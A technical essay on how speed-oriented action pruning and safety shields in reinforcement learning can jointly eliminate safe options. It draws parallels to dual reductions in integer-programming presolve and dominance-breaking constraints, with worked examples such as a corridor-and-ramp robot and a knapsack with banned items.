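# Pruning an agent's actions for speed without losing its safe options

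## Two kinds of action filter and how they fail together

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and selects an action, as when a driving program selects a steering angle. When the list of possible actions is long, engineers often shorten it before the agent chooses, either for speed or for safety. A speed filter removes actions judged suboptimal, so that planning or learning has fewer to consider. A safety filter, often called a shield in the literature, removes or replaces actions judged to violate a safety requirement. Some systems use both. Even if neither filter makes an error, together they can remove every safe course of action or leave the agent with only a poor one.

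### States, values and the safety requirement

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward function assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

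A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state. Following a policy produces a series of rewards, and their sum is the return. Usually a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent should find a policy with the highest expected return. A planner computes one from a model of the transitions and rewards, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent improves its policy by trial and error.

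This search uses two kinds of value. V(s), the value of a state s, is the expected return from s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Q(s, a), the value of an action a in s, is the expected return if the agent takes a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. V(s) = max Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions available in s. Both values therefore depend on which actions are available. Removing an action from s can lower V(s), and with it the value of every earlier state from which the agent can reach s.

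The simplest safety requirement is a set of states that the agent must never enter. A safe policy meets this requirement from the starting state onward, and the safe optimum is the highest value any safe policy achieves. A state is viable if at least one safe policy exists from it. A state can be permitted but not viable, as a water tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper illustrates. The tank holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. At 95 litres the tank is still below its limit, but opening the valve may add six litres before the controller can close it again, so the safety filter blocks opening at any level above 93.

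### Pruning for speed

Each action available to an agent adds to the work of planning and learning. A planner that looks h steps ahead with b actions per step faces b^h sequences, so halving b divides the work of an exhaustive search by 2^h. A learner has to try an action, often many times, before it can estimate the action's value well.

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, measured the gain for a simulated car. Their full list had 22 actions, pairing 11 steering angles with two throttle settings. The reduced list had ten, pairing five small adjustments to the current steering angle with two throttle settings. With the reduced list, training began to converge after about a million steps, roughly twice as fast as with the full list, and the car's success rate was comparable. Savings can be far larger in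 other domains. Delavari and colleagues cite an experiment by Woo and Sung on five-by-five tic-tac-toe, which removed 99.67% of state-action pairs and still matched ordinary Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning Q from experience.

Under their definition, action-space reduction should speed up learning "without (ideally) discarding the optimal solution". A speed filter is exact if it removes action a in state s precisely when Q(s, a) < V(s), that is, when a better action is available. Such a filter cannot lose the optimum of the problem for which Q and V were computed, but that guarantee does not extend to other problems, including the same task with a safety requirement added.

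### Filtering for safety

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced two types of shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions in each state, and the agent picks from that list. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has picked and, if it is unsafe, executes a safe one instead. Recent papers, including *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), call them pre-shields and post-shields.

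Both are based on the same computation. It starts with all states outside the forbidden set and removes any state in which every action might lead to a forbidden or removed state, repeating until a pass removes nothing. The remaining states are viable, and an action is safe if it can lead only to them. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) summarise the guarantees of a classical shield of this kind. An agent that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and the shield leaves a policy that was already safe unchanged.

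The shield must also leave the agent at least one action. Alshiekh and colleagues include this in their definition of correctness, and the proof is short. By construction, every viable state has an action that leads only to viable states, so an agent that starts in one can always continue. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) bases its whole framework on the same induction. The induction works only if the agent can take that action, which it can as long as nothing else is deleting actions.

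Krasowski and colleagues also classify the ways of intervening. A post-posed filter can replace the agent's action with another safe one, either drawn at random or supplied by a backup controller, or with the safe action nearest to the agent's choice. Preemptive filtering is called action masking. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that exposes the mask at every training step as a row of yes-or-no values, one for each action.

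The shield's position matters once the agent's actions are limited to a shortlist. Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the agent submit a ranking of several actions, not necessarily all of them, to a post-posed shield. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, or finds one outside the ranking if every ranked action is unsafe. A safety mask cannot restore an action that the shortlist left out. An engineer who has one mask for speed and another for safety will naturally combine them with a logical AND, which leaves the agent only the actions that both masks allow.

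### The corridor and the ramp

A delivery robot starts in state s0. It can turn into a corridor, which leads to s1, or take a ramp, which leads to s2. Neither action gives a reward. Something blocks the corridor. At s1 the robot can push through for a reward of 10, which is unsafe because it ends in a forbidden state, or back out for a reward of 1, which is safe. At s2 it can only drive on, which is safe, for a reward of 6. All three actions at s1 and s2 end the episode. The environment is deterministic, and γ is 1.

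| State | Action | Result | Reward | Safe | Value ignoring safety | Value under the safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | corridor | s1 | 0 | yes | 10 | 1 |
| s0 | ramp | s2 | 0 | yes | 6 | 6 |
| s1 | push | end | 10 | no | 10 | not allowed |
| s1 | back out | end | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| s2 | drive | end | 6 | yes | 6 | 6 |

Without the safety requirement, the best plan is corridor, then push, for a return of 10. An exact speed filter removes back out at s1, where push is better (10 against 1), and ramp at s0, where corridor is better (10 against 6). The best plan survives, so the speed filter meets its guarantee. The safety filter, computed on the full list, removes only push. Corridor stays because the robot can still back out from s1. Both safe trajectories survive, so the safety filter also meets its guarantee.

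Together, the two filters remove ramp, back out and push. Corridor and drive remain, but the robot can no longer reach the state in which it could drive. It turns into the corridor, arrives at s1 and has no permitted action there. The two safe trajectories, worth 1 and 6, are gone. The order of the filters doesn't matter, because each removes a fixed list of actions regardless of what the other has removed.

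The filters failed together because each relied on an action that the other removed. The speed filter removed "back out" because "push" was available, but the safety filter removed "push". The safety filter kept "corridor" because "back out" was available, but the speed filter removed "back out".

Running the safety computation again on the pruned list makes this problem worse. Running it only on the pruned list from the start takes less compute, because the model is smaller, but gives the same result. At s1 the only remaining action is push, so the computation removes s1. At s0 the only remaining action leads to s1, so it removes s0 too. The starting state is then not viable, and the computation returns that no safe policy exists. This is correct for the pruned problem, but the robot's actual problem has two safe policies, so an engineer who believes the result may loosen the safety requirement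 or give up the task for no reason.

Any filter that judges safety from a limited set of possible futures can make the same error. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) assesses a proposed input by sampling control sequences at each step. The sample may contain no safe sequence even when one exists, so the guarantee against needless intervention is probabilistic.

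A speed filter that removes fewer actions can leave the robot safe but still make it perform worse. Suppose it removes ramp but keeps back out. The safety filter again removes push, and the robot turns into the corridor, backs out and collects 1. It never runs out of actions or enters a forbidden state, but the best safe policy would have collected 6. Designers may want a pair of filters to preserve every safe policy, every optimal safe policy, or just one optimal safe policy, but this pair does none of these.

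Control engineers have known a related problem for decades. They use supervisors, which are controllers that disable events in a plant, and call a supervisor nonblocking if the plant can always still complete its task. Engineers often compute a separate supervisor for each requirement instead of one for all of them, a practice that *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) credits to Wonham and Ramadge (1988). Each supervisor is safe, nonblocking and as permissive as possible, but together they can prevent the plant from completing its task. *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* (2025) treats such conflict as the general case and adds coordinators on top of the individual supervisors to prevent it. Those conflicts arise between requirements, whereas a speed filter can cause one even with a single safety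 requirement, because it discards permitted actions in favor of others that may turn out to be forbidden.

### No action left, a dead end found later, a wrong value

The example contains three separate failures, and they differ in how soon anybody notices.

At s1 the robot has no action left because no action passes both filters, and the software has to handle this immediately. The usual formula for a masked policy, which Krasowski and colleagues give, divides the probability of each safe action by the total probability of all safe actions. With no safe actions left, the formula divides zero by zero.

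Robot controllers now in development regularly run into empty lists. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a typical pipeline that draws 8 or 16 candidate movements, scores them with a learned model, discards those that fail a hard safety check, and turns to a series of emergency measures if none passes. The shortlist acts as the speed filter, although it contains only what a policy proposes and comes with no proof of optimality. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how often such a shortlist contains no safe movement. The experiments used a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into short bursts of robot movement, and tested each burst for safety in an exact copy of the simulator. When the policy's first choice was unsafe, none of 64 sampled candidates was safe in 43% of cases on one set of household-style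 tasks and 44% on another.

The shortlist caused most of those cases. For 171 decisions at which all 64 samples had failed, Bolla tried small systematic edits to the policy's first choice and found a safe movement in 76.6% of them. Drawing another 64 samples helped in only 6.4%. Safe actions therefore usually existed close to the first choice, but the policy rarely sampled them. However, "safe" here covers only half a second of simulated time, and unsafe first choices were rare (the filter departed from the first choice at fewer than 5% of decisions). In a test of 100 paired runs, using the edits in place of two simple emergency motions did not make whole episodes safer.

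The problem does not show at s0, where the robot has an action, *corridor*, that the safety filter has approved. The robot reaches a dead end only after it has moved and can no longer choose *ramp*. This can happen even when the list of actions at s0 is complete. If the speed filter removes only *back out*, the robot can still choose between *corridor* and *ramp* at s0, and both are approved, but *corridor* leads to a state with no exit.

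To guard against dead ends, one of the eight conditions in Zhong and colleagues' safety check requires that the robot still be able to carry out a certified braking manoeuvre at the end of the movement it is about to execute. They point out that without this condition, a robot can enter states from which no admissible continuation exists. In their simulations, collisions occurred in 11% of episodes with a one-step geometric check and in 4% with the full check, but the full check adds other conditions too, so the whole reduction cannot be attributed to the braking condition. The braking manoeuvre is a fixed emergency routine that doesn't depend on the shortlist. This matters for pruning because braking and backing out earn little reward, so a speed filter discards such actions first, yet the viability of a state tends to depend on them.

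A wrong value is the hardest of the three to notice, because no list is ever empty. Corridor's value of 10 assumes the robot will push. For a robot that may not push, corridor is worth 1. The mistaken 10 made ramp look dispensable. It does harm even without a speed filter. An agent guided by the old values chooses corridor, and a post-posed shield steps in only at s1, when the return of 6 is already out of reach. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a post-posed shield ensures safety but may lower performance, because it forces a safe but suboptimal policy on the agent in dangerous situations.

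Part of the remedy is to compute values over the actions the agent is allowed to take. Krasowski and colleagues restrict the maximum over next actions to safe ones when they train with a mask, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the part of a learner that estimates values on the action executed, not only on an unsafe one the agent proposed. Neither measure restores an action that a speed filter has already deleted. With ramp gone, a correctly masked calculation gives s0 a value of 1, and further training will not raise it to 6.

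### When unsafe actions never pay

The conflict in the example depends on the unsafe action earning a high reward. In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) present the closest published design to a deliberate combination of the two filters. Their agent keeps only actions that are both safe and possibly optimal. They rule out the conflict by assuming that every unsafe action ends the episode and earns the lowest possible reward, strictly less than any other step. An unsafe action should then never be optimal, so the best unconstrained plan is already safe and the filters do not conflict.

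Suppose the reward for push in the example is −1 instead of 10. Back out is now the better action at s1, corridor is worth 1, and ramp is worth 6. An exact speed filter removes push and corridor, the safety filter removes push, and the robot takes the ramp and drives on. In experiments by Politowicz and colleagues, an agent with handwritten rules of this sort learned to balance a pole on a cart in 200 episodes, while an unfiltered deep Q-learning agent had not converged after 500.

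This assumption is strong, though, because unsafe shortcuts often earn more reward, which is a large part of why anyone installs a safety filter. An action that gets the lowest reward and ends the episode early is not always suboptimal, contrary to what Politowicz and colleagues infer. Suppose every ordinary step has a reward of −1, the only safe route takes ten steps, and an unsafe action has a reward of −2 and ends the episode immediately. The unsafe action returns −2 and the safe route −10. An exact speed filter keeps the unsafe action and removes the safe route. The safety filter then removes the unsafe action, leaving the agent with no actions at s1 again. To prevent this, the penalty for the unsafe action would have to exceed the total step penalty the agent can avoid by ending the episode early.

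## Choosing what the pruned action set must preserve

In the corridor and ramp example, the speed filter met its guarantee, but the guarantee applied to a problem with no safety requirement. A useful guarantee has to be about safe policies. It can be stronger or weaker, and its strength determines which other filters can run alongside the speed filter.

### Three promises

Let S be the set of safe policies and O the set of safe policies that achieve the safe optimum. A policy here assigns one action to each state, and two policies count as the same if they differ only in states they never reach. A finite problem then has finitely many policies, so O has at least one member if any safe policy exists. Let K be the set of policies that survive a filter, meaning they never take an action that the filter deletes.

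The designer of a filter can promise one of three things about K:

- All-safe: every safe policy survives, so S ⊆ K.
- All-optimal: every optimal safe policy survives, so O ⊆ K. Worse safe policies may go.
- One-optimal: at least one optimal safe policy survives, so O ∩ K is not empty.

An all-safe filter is also all-optimal because O is part of S. An all-optimal filter is also one-optimal if a safe policy exists.

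In the example, S contains two policies: backing out of the corridor (worth 1) and taking the ramp (worth 6). O contains only the ramp policy. A speed filter that deletes *corridor* is therefore all-optimal but not all-safe.

The weaker the promise, the more a filter can delete. An all-safe filter can delete only actions that no safe policy ever takes, which is little more than a good safety filter already deletes. An all-optimal filter can also delete safe actions that lead to a lower return. A one-optimal filter can delete duplicates as well. For example, if a robot has two identical grippers, the filter can delete every action of the left one. However, the all-safe promise still holds after somebody changes the rewards, because S doesn't depend on them.

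A classical shield is all-safe because it leaves every safe policy unchanged. It also removes every unsafe policy. None of the three promises requires that removal, which is left to the separate safety filter.

### Which promises combine

If each filter deletes a fixed list of actions, the policies that remain after applying both filters are K₁ ∩ K₂, where K₁ and K₂ are the sets of policies that each filter leaves on its own. The proofs follow from this.

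If both filters are all-safe, then S lies inside both K₁ and K₂, and so inside their intersection, which makes the pair all-safe. The same argument with O in place of S shows that two all-optimal filters make an all-optimal pair. A mixed pair is also all-optimal, because the all-safe filter keeps all of S, which includes O. The same reasoning applies to any number of filters, so a designer can stack more than two of these kinds.

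If we add a single one-optimal filter to such a stack, the whole stack is one-optimal. The new filter keeps some policy π from O, and the other filters keep all of O, so every filter keeps π.

Two one-optimal filters can conflict. Give the robot a second ramp, just as good as the first. One filter deletes the left ramp because the right one is equally good, and another deletes the right ramp because the left one is. Each keeps an optimal safe policy, but no optimal safe policy survives both. (A filter computed on what the other has left would not make this mistake.)

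These results concern whole policies and don't rule out dead ends. A speed filter that deletes only *back out* is all-optimal because the ramp policy survives, but combining the filter with a shield leaves the corridor without an exit. The pruned set still contains the best safe policy, but an agent that deviates from it can get stuck in the corridor.

### A guarantee that ignores safety

Let U be the set of policies that are optimal when the safety requirement is ignored. An exact speed filter computed without that requirement keeps every policy in U.

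If no policy in U is safe, as in the corridor example, keeping U tells the designer nothing about S.

If some policy in U is safe, the safe optimum equals the unconstrained optimum, so O is exactly the safe part of U. A filter that keeps all of U then keeps all of O, so it happens to be all-optimal. Politowicz and colleagues tried to ensure this by assuming that unsafe actions are never advantageous. Even in this case, a filter that keeps only one member of U may keep an unsafe one.

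So a filter whose proof ignores safety provides none of the three guarantees. Whether it meets one in practice depends on whether an unconstrained optimum is safe, and a designer who already knew that would have less need for a safety filter.

### The same distinction in integer programming

Developers of optimisation software have dealt with this problem in another form. An integer program is the problem of finding values for several variables, some or all of them whole numbers, that maximise or minimise a linear objective while satisfying linear constraints. An assignment that satisfies every constraint is a feasible solution. Before searching, a solver runs presolve, a collection of routines that shrink the problem, for instance by fixing a variable to a single value. Presolve acts as a speed filter, and Wang, Chen and Dai (2026) write in *Enhancing Presolve in Mixed Integer Programming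 by Combining Probing and Dual Fixing* that it can frequently turn an intractable problem into an easy one.

The field classifies these routines by what they preserve, and the classes match the three promises once "feasible solution" replaces "safe policy". *Certifying MIP-Based Presolve Reductions for 0–1 Integer Linear Programs* (Hoen, Oertel and colleagues, 2024) defines them. A primal reduction preserves all feasible solutions. A weak dual reduction may remove suboptimal solutions but preserves all optimal ones. A strong dual reduction may also remove optimal solutions, as long as at least one remains. Primal reductions are feasibility-based because the constraints alone justify them, while both kinds of dual reduction are objective-based.

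Whether a reduction is weak or strong can depend on a single coefficient. Berthold's lecture slides *Presolving* (2024) describe a common rule called dual fixing. In a problem that minimises cost, if lowering a variable never makes any constraint harder to satisfy and never raises the cost, the solver can fix the variable at its lower bound. Wang and colleagues point out that this reduction is weak if the variable's cost coefficient is positive, since any solution with a higher value was strictly worse. If the coefficient is zero, a solution with a higher value may have been just as good, so the reduction is strong.

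Wang and colleagues also give an example in which two strong reductions conflict. It has three variables, each 0 or 1, and the solver in effect maximises x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≤ x₂. In the best solutions, x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₃ can be 0 or 1.

The solver first tests the case x₁ = 1. The first constraint then holds automatically, the second is easier to satisfy with a low x₃, and x₃ doesn't affect the objective. The solver therefore derives the rule that x₃ can be 0 whenever x₁ is 1. It then tests x₂ = 1. The second constraint now holds automatically and the first is easier to satisfy with a high x₃, so the solver derives the rule that x₃ can equal x₂ in every case. Either rule alone preserves an optimal solution, but together they rule out x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the best value falls from 2 to 1. The error isn't apparent because the solver still returns a feasible solution.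 One of the remedies Wang and colleagues propose is to break such ties in the same direction every time.

### What a late constraint does to earlier removals

A safety filter that runs after a speed filter corresponds to a late constraint, which the solver applies only after presolve. Users need late constraints when they have to generate constraints during the search, as in Gurobi's example of the travelling salesman problem.

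Gurobi, which makes a commercial solver, explains the two kinds of removal on a help page with four variables, each 0 or 1:

maximise x + y + 2z
subject to x + 2y + 3z ≤ 4 and x + y ≥ w

Written as (w, x, y, z), the best solutions are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1). Both are worth 3.

Presolve starts with the constraints. If y and z were both 1, the first constraint would require 5 ≤ 4, so every feasible solution must satisfy y + z ≤ 1. This new inequality, together with the limits on the variables, implies the first constraint, so presolve can replace the first constraint with it without losing any feasible solutions.

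Presolve then uses the objective. The variable w adds nothing to the objective, and the only constraint on it gets easier to satisfy as w gets smaller, so presolve fixes w to 0. This is a strong dual reduction, and it removes (1, 1, 0, 1). The constraint x + y ≥ 0 now always holds, so presolve drops it. Since x no longer appears in any constraint and adds to the objective, presolve fixes x to 1. Both y and z also add to the objective, so one of them should be 1, which lets presolve replace y by 1 − z. The objective becomes z + 2, so presolve fixes z to 1 and gets the answer, 3, without a search.

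Suppose a user now adds the constraint w = 1, after presolve has run. The solution (1, 1, 0, 1) satisfies this constraint and is still worth 3, but presolve has removed it by fixing w to 0. The solver would therefore report that the problem is infeasible. The robot's safety computation made the same error when it ran on the pruned list and found no safe policy.

A presolve limited to weak reductions would have passed this test, because both optimal solutions would have survived. It would fail if the late constraint were x = 0 instead. The best solution would then be (0, 0, 0, 1), worth 2, but the weak reduction that fixed x to 1 would already have removed it. *Push* and *back out* follow the same pattern, in which the late constraint forbids the best option after the solver has discarded the second best.

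The inequality y + z ≤ 1 passes both tests and would pass any other. Let F be the set of feasible solutions and L the set of assignments that a late constraint allows. If presolve keeps all of F, it also keeps F ∩ L for any L. Feasibility-based removals are therefore compatible with every late constraint, whereas objective-based removals may not be, because they can discard feasible solutions.

### How solvers guard against it

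Gurobi turns off dual reductions when the user sets the LazyConstraints parameter to 1. The company tells users to do this whenever they add constraints through a callback, which is their own code that runs during the search. Gurobi also turns off dual reductions when the user wants all optimal solutions. In *Lazy Constraints with Presolve*, a thread on the company's forum, a respondent, Maliheh, explains that some presolve procedures rely on knowing the whole feasible region and must be disabled.

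IBM's *primal and dual reduction type*, a page on its solver CPLEX, describes the same automatic switch. The *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022) describes a slightly broader rule. By default, COPT turns off dual reductions as soon as the user installs a callback that could reject a candidate solution, even if the callback never adds a constraint. The user can override this, for example if the callback only prints information.

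FICO Xpress leaves more to the user. According to FICO's documentation page *MIPDUALREDUCTIONS*, dual reductions assume that the solver knows all constraints, and the default setting guarantees only that one optimal solution remains. FICO recommends that users who apply external constraints through callbacks set MIPDUALREDUCTIONS to 0. Any solution that satisfies their constraints then has a counterpart in the reduced problem, which is the all-safe promise.

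SCIP, a solver developed largely by academics, has separate switches for strong and weak dual reductions, as SCIP++'s *scippp::params::MISC Namespace Reference* shows. SCIP's *How to add constraint handlers* also requires anyone who writes a new type of constraint to supply a function that locks each variable against being raised or lowered if that change could violate the constraint. Dual fixing may lower a variable only if no constraint has locked it against lowering.

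In Gurobi's example, a lock against lowering w would have been enough to keep (1, 1, 0, 1) available for the late constraint w = 1, and presolve could still have fixed x, y and z. Locks therefore keep much of the pruning that a general switch gives up. Whoever adds the late constraint doesn't have to write it out in advance, but does have to know which changes could violate it.

The scheme depends on constraint handlers declaring their locks correctly. M. Kruber's question on a programming forum, *constraint handler for lazy constraints and presolving*, describes a failure when the lock function was left empty. The problem was to minimize x₁, with exactly one of x₀ and x₁ equal to 1. A late constraint forbade x₀ = 1, but with no lock declared, presolve set x₀ to 1 and removed both variables and the constraint between them. SCIP then reported that the problem was infeasible. It found the correct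 solution, x₁ = 1, when Kruber turned off presolve or only dual reductions. Declaring a lock against raising x₀ should also have prevented the error, though nobody in the thread tried it. SCIP's source code allows a handler to declare such a lock even if, like Kruber's, it stores no explicit constraints.

Switching off objective-based removals makes pruning less effective. A reply to Lorenzo in another Gurobi forum thread, *Different behavior of MIPNODE_OBJBND depending on LazyConstraints param*, calls dual reductions quite powerful and warns that the solver becomes less effective without them. An agent would probably lose even more, because a speed filter exists to delete suboptimal actions and could delete few if it were limited to feasibility-based reasoning. Something like SCIP's locks looks more promising to me than a general switch, because a designer often knows which direction is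 dangerous (more speed, less distance) long before anyone has computed the full safety filter.

### When the safety filter is too cautious

So far, the safety filter has removed every unsafe policy and no safe ones. Real filters, such as those that estimate safety from a sample of control sequences, often remove some safe policies too.

Suppose an engineer proves that the robot's speed filter is all-optimal under the true safety requirement. The speed filter deletes *corridor*, which is worth less than *ramp*. But the robot's safety filter raises a false alarm at s2 and blocks *drive*, so the robot takes the ramp and has no action left. If the safety filter looks ahead, it blocks *ramp* too, and the robot is stuck at s0. If the speed filter had kept *corridor*, the safety filter would have allowed the robot to enter the corridor and back out, for a return of 1.

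The composition proof doesn't apply here because it requires a safety filter that keeps at least the optimal safe policies, and this one blocks the only optimal safe policy. The speed filter's proof is correct, and the safety filter blocks everything unsafe.

The remedy is to prove the speed filter's promise relative to the safety filter that will run. Let S′ be the set of policies that safety filter permits, and O′ the best policies in S′. All three promises still make sense with S′ and O′ in place of S and O. The running safety filter is all-safe in this new sense because S′ is defined as what it keeps, so it can be combined with any one speed filter that satisfies one of the promises. In the example, S′ contains only the corridor policy. A speed filter proved relative to S′ may delete *ramp* but has to keep *corridor* and *back out*, and the robot collects 1. It loses the other 5 because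 of the false alarm, whichever speed filter it uses.

Sometimes the engineer has to write the speed filter before the safety filter is final. It is then enough to prove the speed filter all-safe against the true requirement, as long as the final safety filter errs only by being too cautious. Every policy the safety filter permits (S′) is then also in S, and the speed filter keeps all of S. The excess caution acts as one more late constraint. An all-optimal speed filter still works if the safety filter permits at least one truly optimal safe policy. A one-optimal speed filter works only if the safety filter permits an optimal policy that the speed filter kept.

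Loosening the safety filter causes a different problem. If the engineer fixes the false alarm, *drive* becomes available again, but a speed filter that deleted *ramp* while the alarm was in place now limits the robot to a return of 1 when 6 is possible. Even an all-safe proof fails here, because it covered only the policies that the old filter permitted. Any change to the threshold, in either direction, is therefore a reason to recheck the proof.

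In the table, "safe" means permitted by the safety filter that will run, and each filter deletes a fixed list of actions.

| Speed filters running with the safety filter | What is certain to survive | If the safety filter later becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of all-safe filters | All safe policies | All policies that are still safe survive |
| Any number of all-safe and all-optimal filters | All optimal safe policies | Holds if at least one of these policies is still safe |
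| The same, plus a single one-optimal filter | At least one optimal safe policy | Holds if a surviving optimal policy is still safe |
| Two or more one-optimal filters | Nothing, without a further proof | Nothing |
| Any filter whose proof ignores safety | Nothing, without a further proof | Nothing |

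## Proving that one pruning rule respects the safety constraints

To prove that a speed filter meets one of these guarantees, a designer must show that everything the filter removes has a safe replacement that is at least as good. Constraint programming offers a general method for such proofs. The field resembles integer programming, but its solvers also accept nonlinear constraints, such as "these five variables all take different values". Chu and Stuckey (2014), in *Dominance breaking constraints*, developed the method for problems in which each variable has finitely many possible values and the solver minimises a cost f.

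### Why an unsafe plan cannot replace a safe one

A "solution" here means a feasible solution, as in integer programming. Chu and Stuckey compare assignments, feasible or not, through a dominance relation, written A ≺ B and read "A dominates B". Whenever A ≺ B, one of the following must be true:

- A is a solution and B is not.
- A and B are both solutions, and f(A) ≤ f(B).
- Neither A nor B is a solution, and f(A) ≤ f(B).

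The relation must also be transitive (if A ≺ B and B ≺ C, then A ≺ C) and irreflexive (no assignment dominates itself). These two properties exclude loops, because if A dominated B and B dominated A, transitivity would make A dominate itself, which irreflexivity forbids.

By their Theorem 1, a solver may remove every dominated assignment without changing the optimal value, and without making a solvable problem unsolvable. The proof follows a chain of replacements. Start with an optimal solution A₀. If the solver removes it, some A₁ dominates it. A non-solution can never dominate a solution, so A₁ is a solution with f(A₁) ≤ f(A₀), which makes it optimal too. If the solver has also removed A₁, some A₂ dominates that, and so on. The chain cannot return to an earlier solution, because that would be a loop, and there are only finitely many solutions. It therefore ends at an optimal solution that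 nothing dominates, and the solver keeps that one. (With infinitely many solutions the chain might never end.)

Adding a safety constraint changes which assignments are solutions. Suppose an engineer ranks the delivery robot's plans by reward alone, so that "corridor, push" (reward 10) ranks above "ramp, drive" (reward 6). Under the safety constraint, "corridor, push" is no longer a solution, but "ramp, drive" still is. The ranking now places a non-solution above a solution, so it isn't a dominance relation and the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof fails at the first link of the chain, which requires A₁ to be a solution.

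Theorem 1 gives only the one-optimal promise, because the solver may discard an optimal solution that ties with its replacement. If every replacement is strictly better than what it replaces, nothing can dominate an optimal solution, so the promise becomes all-optimal.

### Four steps from a mapping to a rule

Ranking all assignments by hand is impractical, so Chu and Stuckey build the relation from mappings. A mapping σ turns any assignment A into another assignment σ(A), for example by swapping the values of two variables. Their method has four steps:

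1. Choose a mapping σ that is likely to turn solutions into better solutions.
2. Find a constraint condition: if a solution A meets it, σ(A) is also a solution.
3. Find an objective condition: if a solution A meets it, σ(A) has a strictly lower cost.
4. Forbid every assignment that meets both conditions.

Any solution that these rules forbid has a replacement, σ(A), that satisfies all the constraints and has a strictly lower cost. Linking each forbidden solution to its replacement, and joining the links into chains, gives a transitive relation. This relation has no loops because the cost falls at every link, so Theorem 1 applies. The argument also holds for several mappings used at once, as long as they all lower the same cost. Rules of this kind are all-optimal. Chu and Stuckey also let the designer add a tie-breaker to the objective, such as preferring the lighter of two equally profitable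 loads. The rules can then remove ties as well, but they are only one-optimal.

The safety requirement belongs in the constraint condition. Chu and Stuckey build that condition from parts, one for each constraint and one for each limit on a variable's values. The part for a constraint c must guarantee that σ(A) satisfies c whenever A satisfies every constraint and limit. If the designer can't find a simpler part, "σ(A) satisfies c" always works. If σ doesn't affect c, the part is empty.

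This makes a rule fairly easy to repair when somebody adds a safety requirement. The existing pieces remain valid, because A now satisfies more constraints than before and the objective condition doesn't involve safety. Only the piece for the new requirement is missing. A rule that removed A whenever σ(A) was allowed and better now removes it only if σ(A) is also safe.

### A knapsack with banned items

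Lee and Zhong (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Dominance Breaking Nogoods*, illustrate dominance with a small knapsack problem. The four items have profits of 3, 1, 6 and 4 and weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The knapsack can hold a total weight of 5, and the aim is to maximise profit. The variable xᵢ is 1 if item i goes in and 0 if it stays out.

The mapping swaps the values of two variables, so if exactly one of the two items is in the knapsack, the other replaces it. The constraint condition is that the swap doesn't increase the weight, and the objective condition is that it increases the profit. Item 1 is lighter and more profitable than item 2, so the swap meets both conditions for any load with item 2 but not item 1, which gives the rule x₁ ≥ x₂. The same argument for items 3 and 4 gives x₃ ≥ x₄. The other four pairs give no rule because the more profitable item is also the heavier one.

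Nine loads fit in the knapsack. Suppose that items 1 and 3 later turn out to be unsafe, and a late constraint bans them.

| Items | Weight | Profit | Survives both rules | Allowed under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | no | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | yes | no |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | no | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | yes | no |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 9 | yes | no |
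| 1 and 4 | 5 | 7 | no | no |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 7 | no | no |

Without the ban, the rules remove four loads and keep the best one, items 1 and 3, worth 9. With the ban, the best load is item 4 alone, worth 4, but the rules have removed it and left only the empty knapsack, worth 0. If the problem also requires the knapsack to contain something, the solver reports that no solution exists.

The objective condition still holds, since exchanging item 4 for item 3 would raise the profit from 4 to 6. The constraint condition now fails because the exchange produces a banned load. To rederive the rule, the designer adds a piece to the constraint condition for x₃ = 0. After the swap, x₃ has the value that x₄ had before, so the new piece is x₄ = 0. But the objective condition needs x₄ = 1, because otherwise there is nothing to exchange. No assignment can meet both conditions, so the rule x₃ ≥ x₄ disappears.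 The rule x₁ ≥ x₂ disappears for the same reason, and item 4 becomes available again.

Rederiving the rules can also produce ones that did not hold before. Before items 1 and 3 were banned, exchanging item 2 for item 4 could overload the knapsack, because items 2 and 3 fit together but items 3 and 4 do not. With the ban, the exchange always fits and raises the profit, so x₄ ≥ x₂ is now a valid rule. Its proof relies on the ban, so the designer would have to check it again if somebody lifted the ban.

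A narrower ban causes a loss that is harder to spot. If only item 1 is unsafe, the best load is items 2 and 3, worth 7. The old rules remove that load because it contains item 2 without item 1, and the solver returns item 3 alone, worth 6. That answer is safe and looks reasonable. The rederived rules drop x₁ ≥ x₂ but keep x₃ ≥ x₄, so the load worth 7 remains available.

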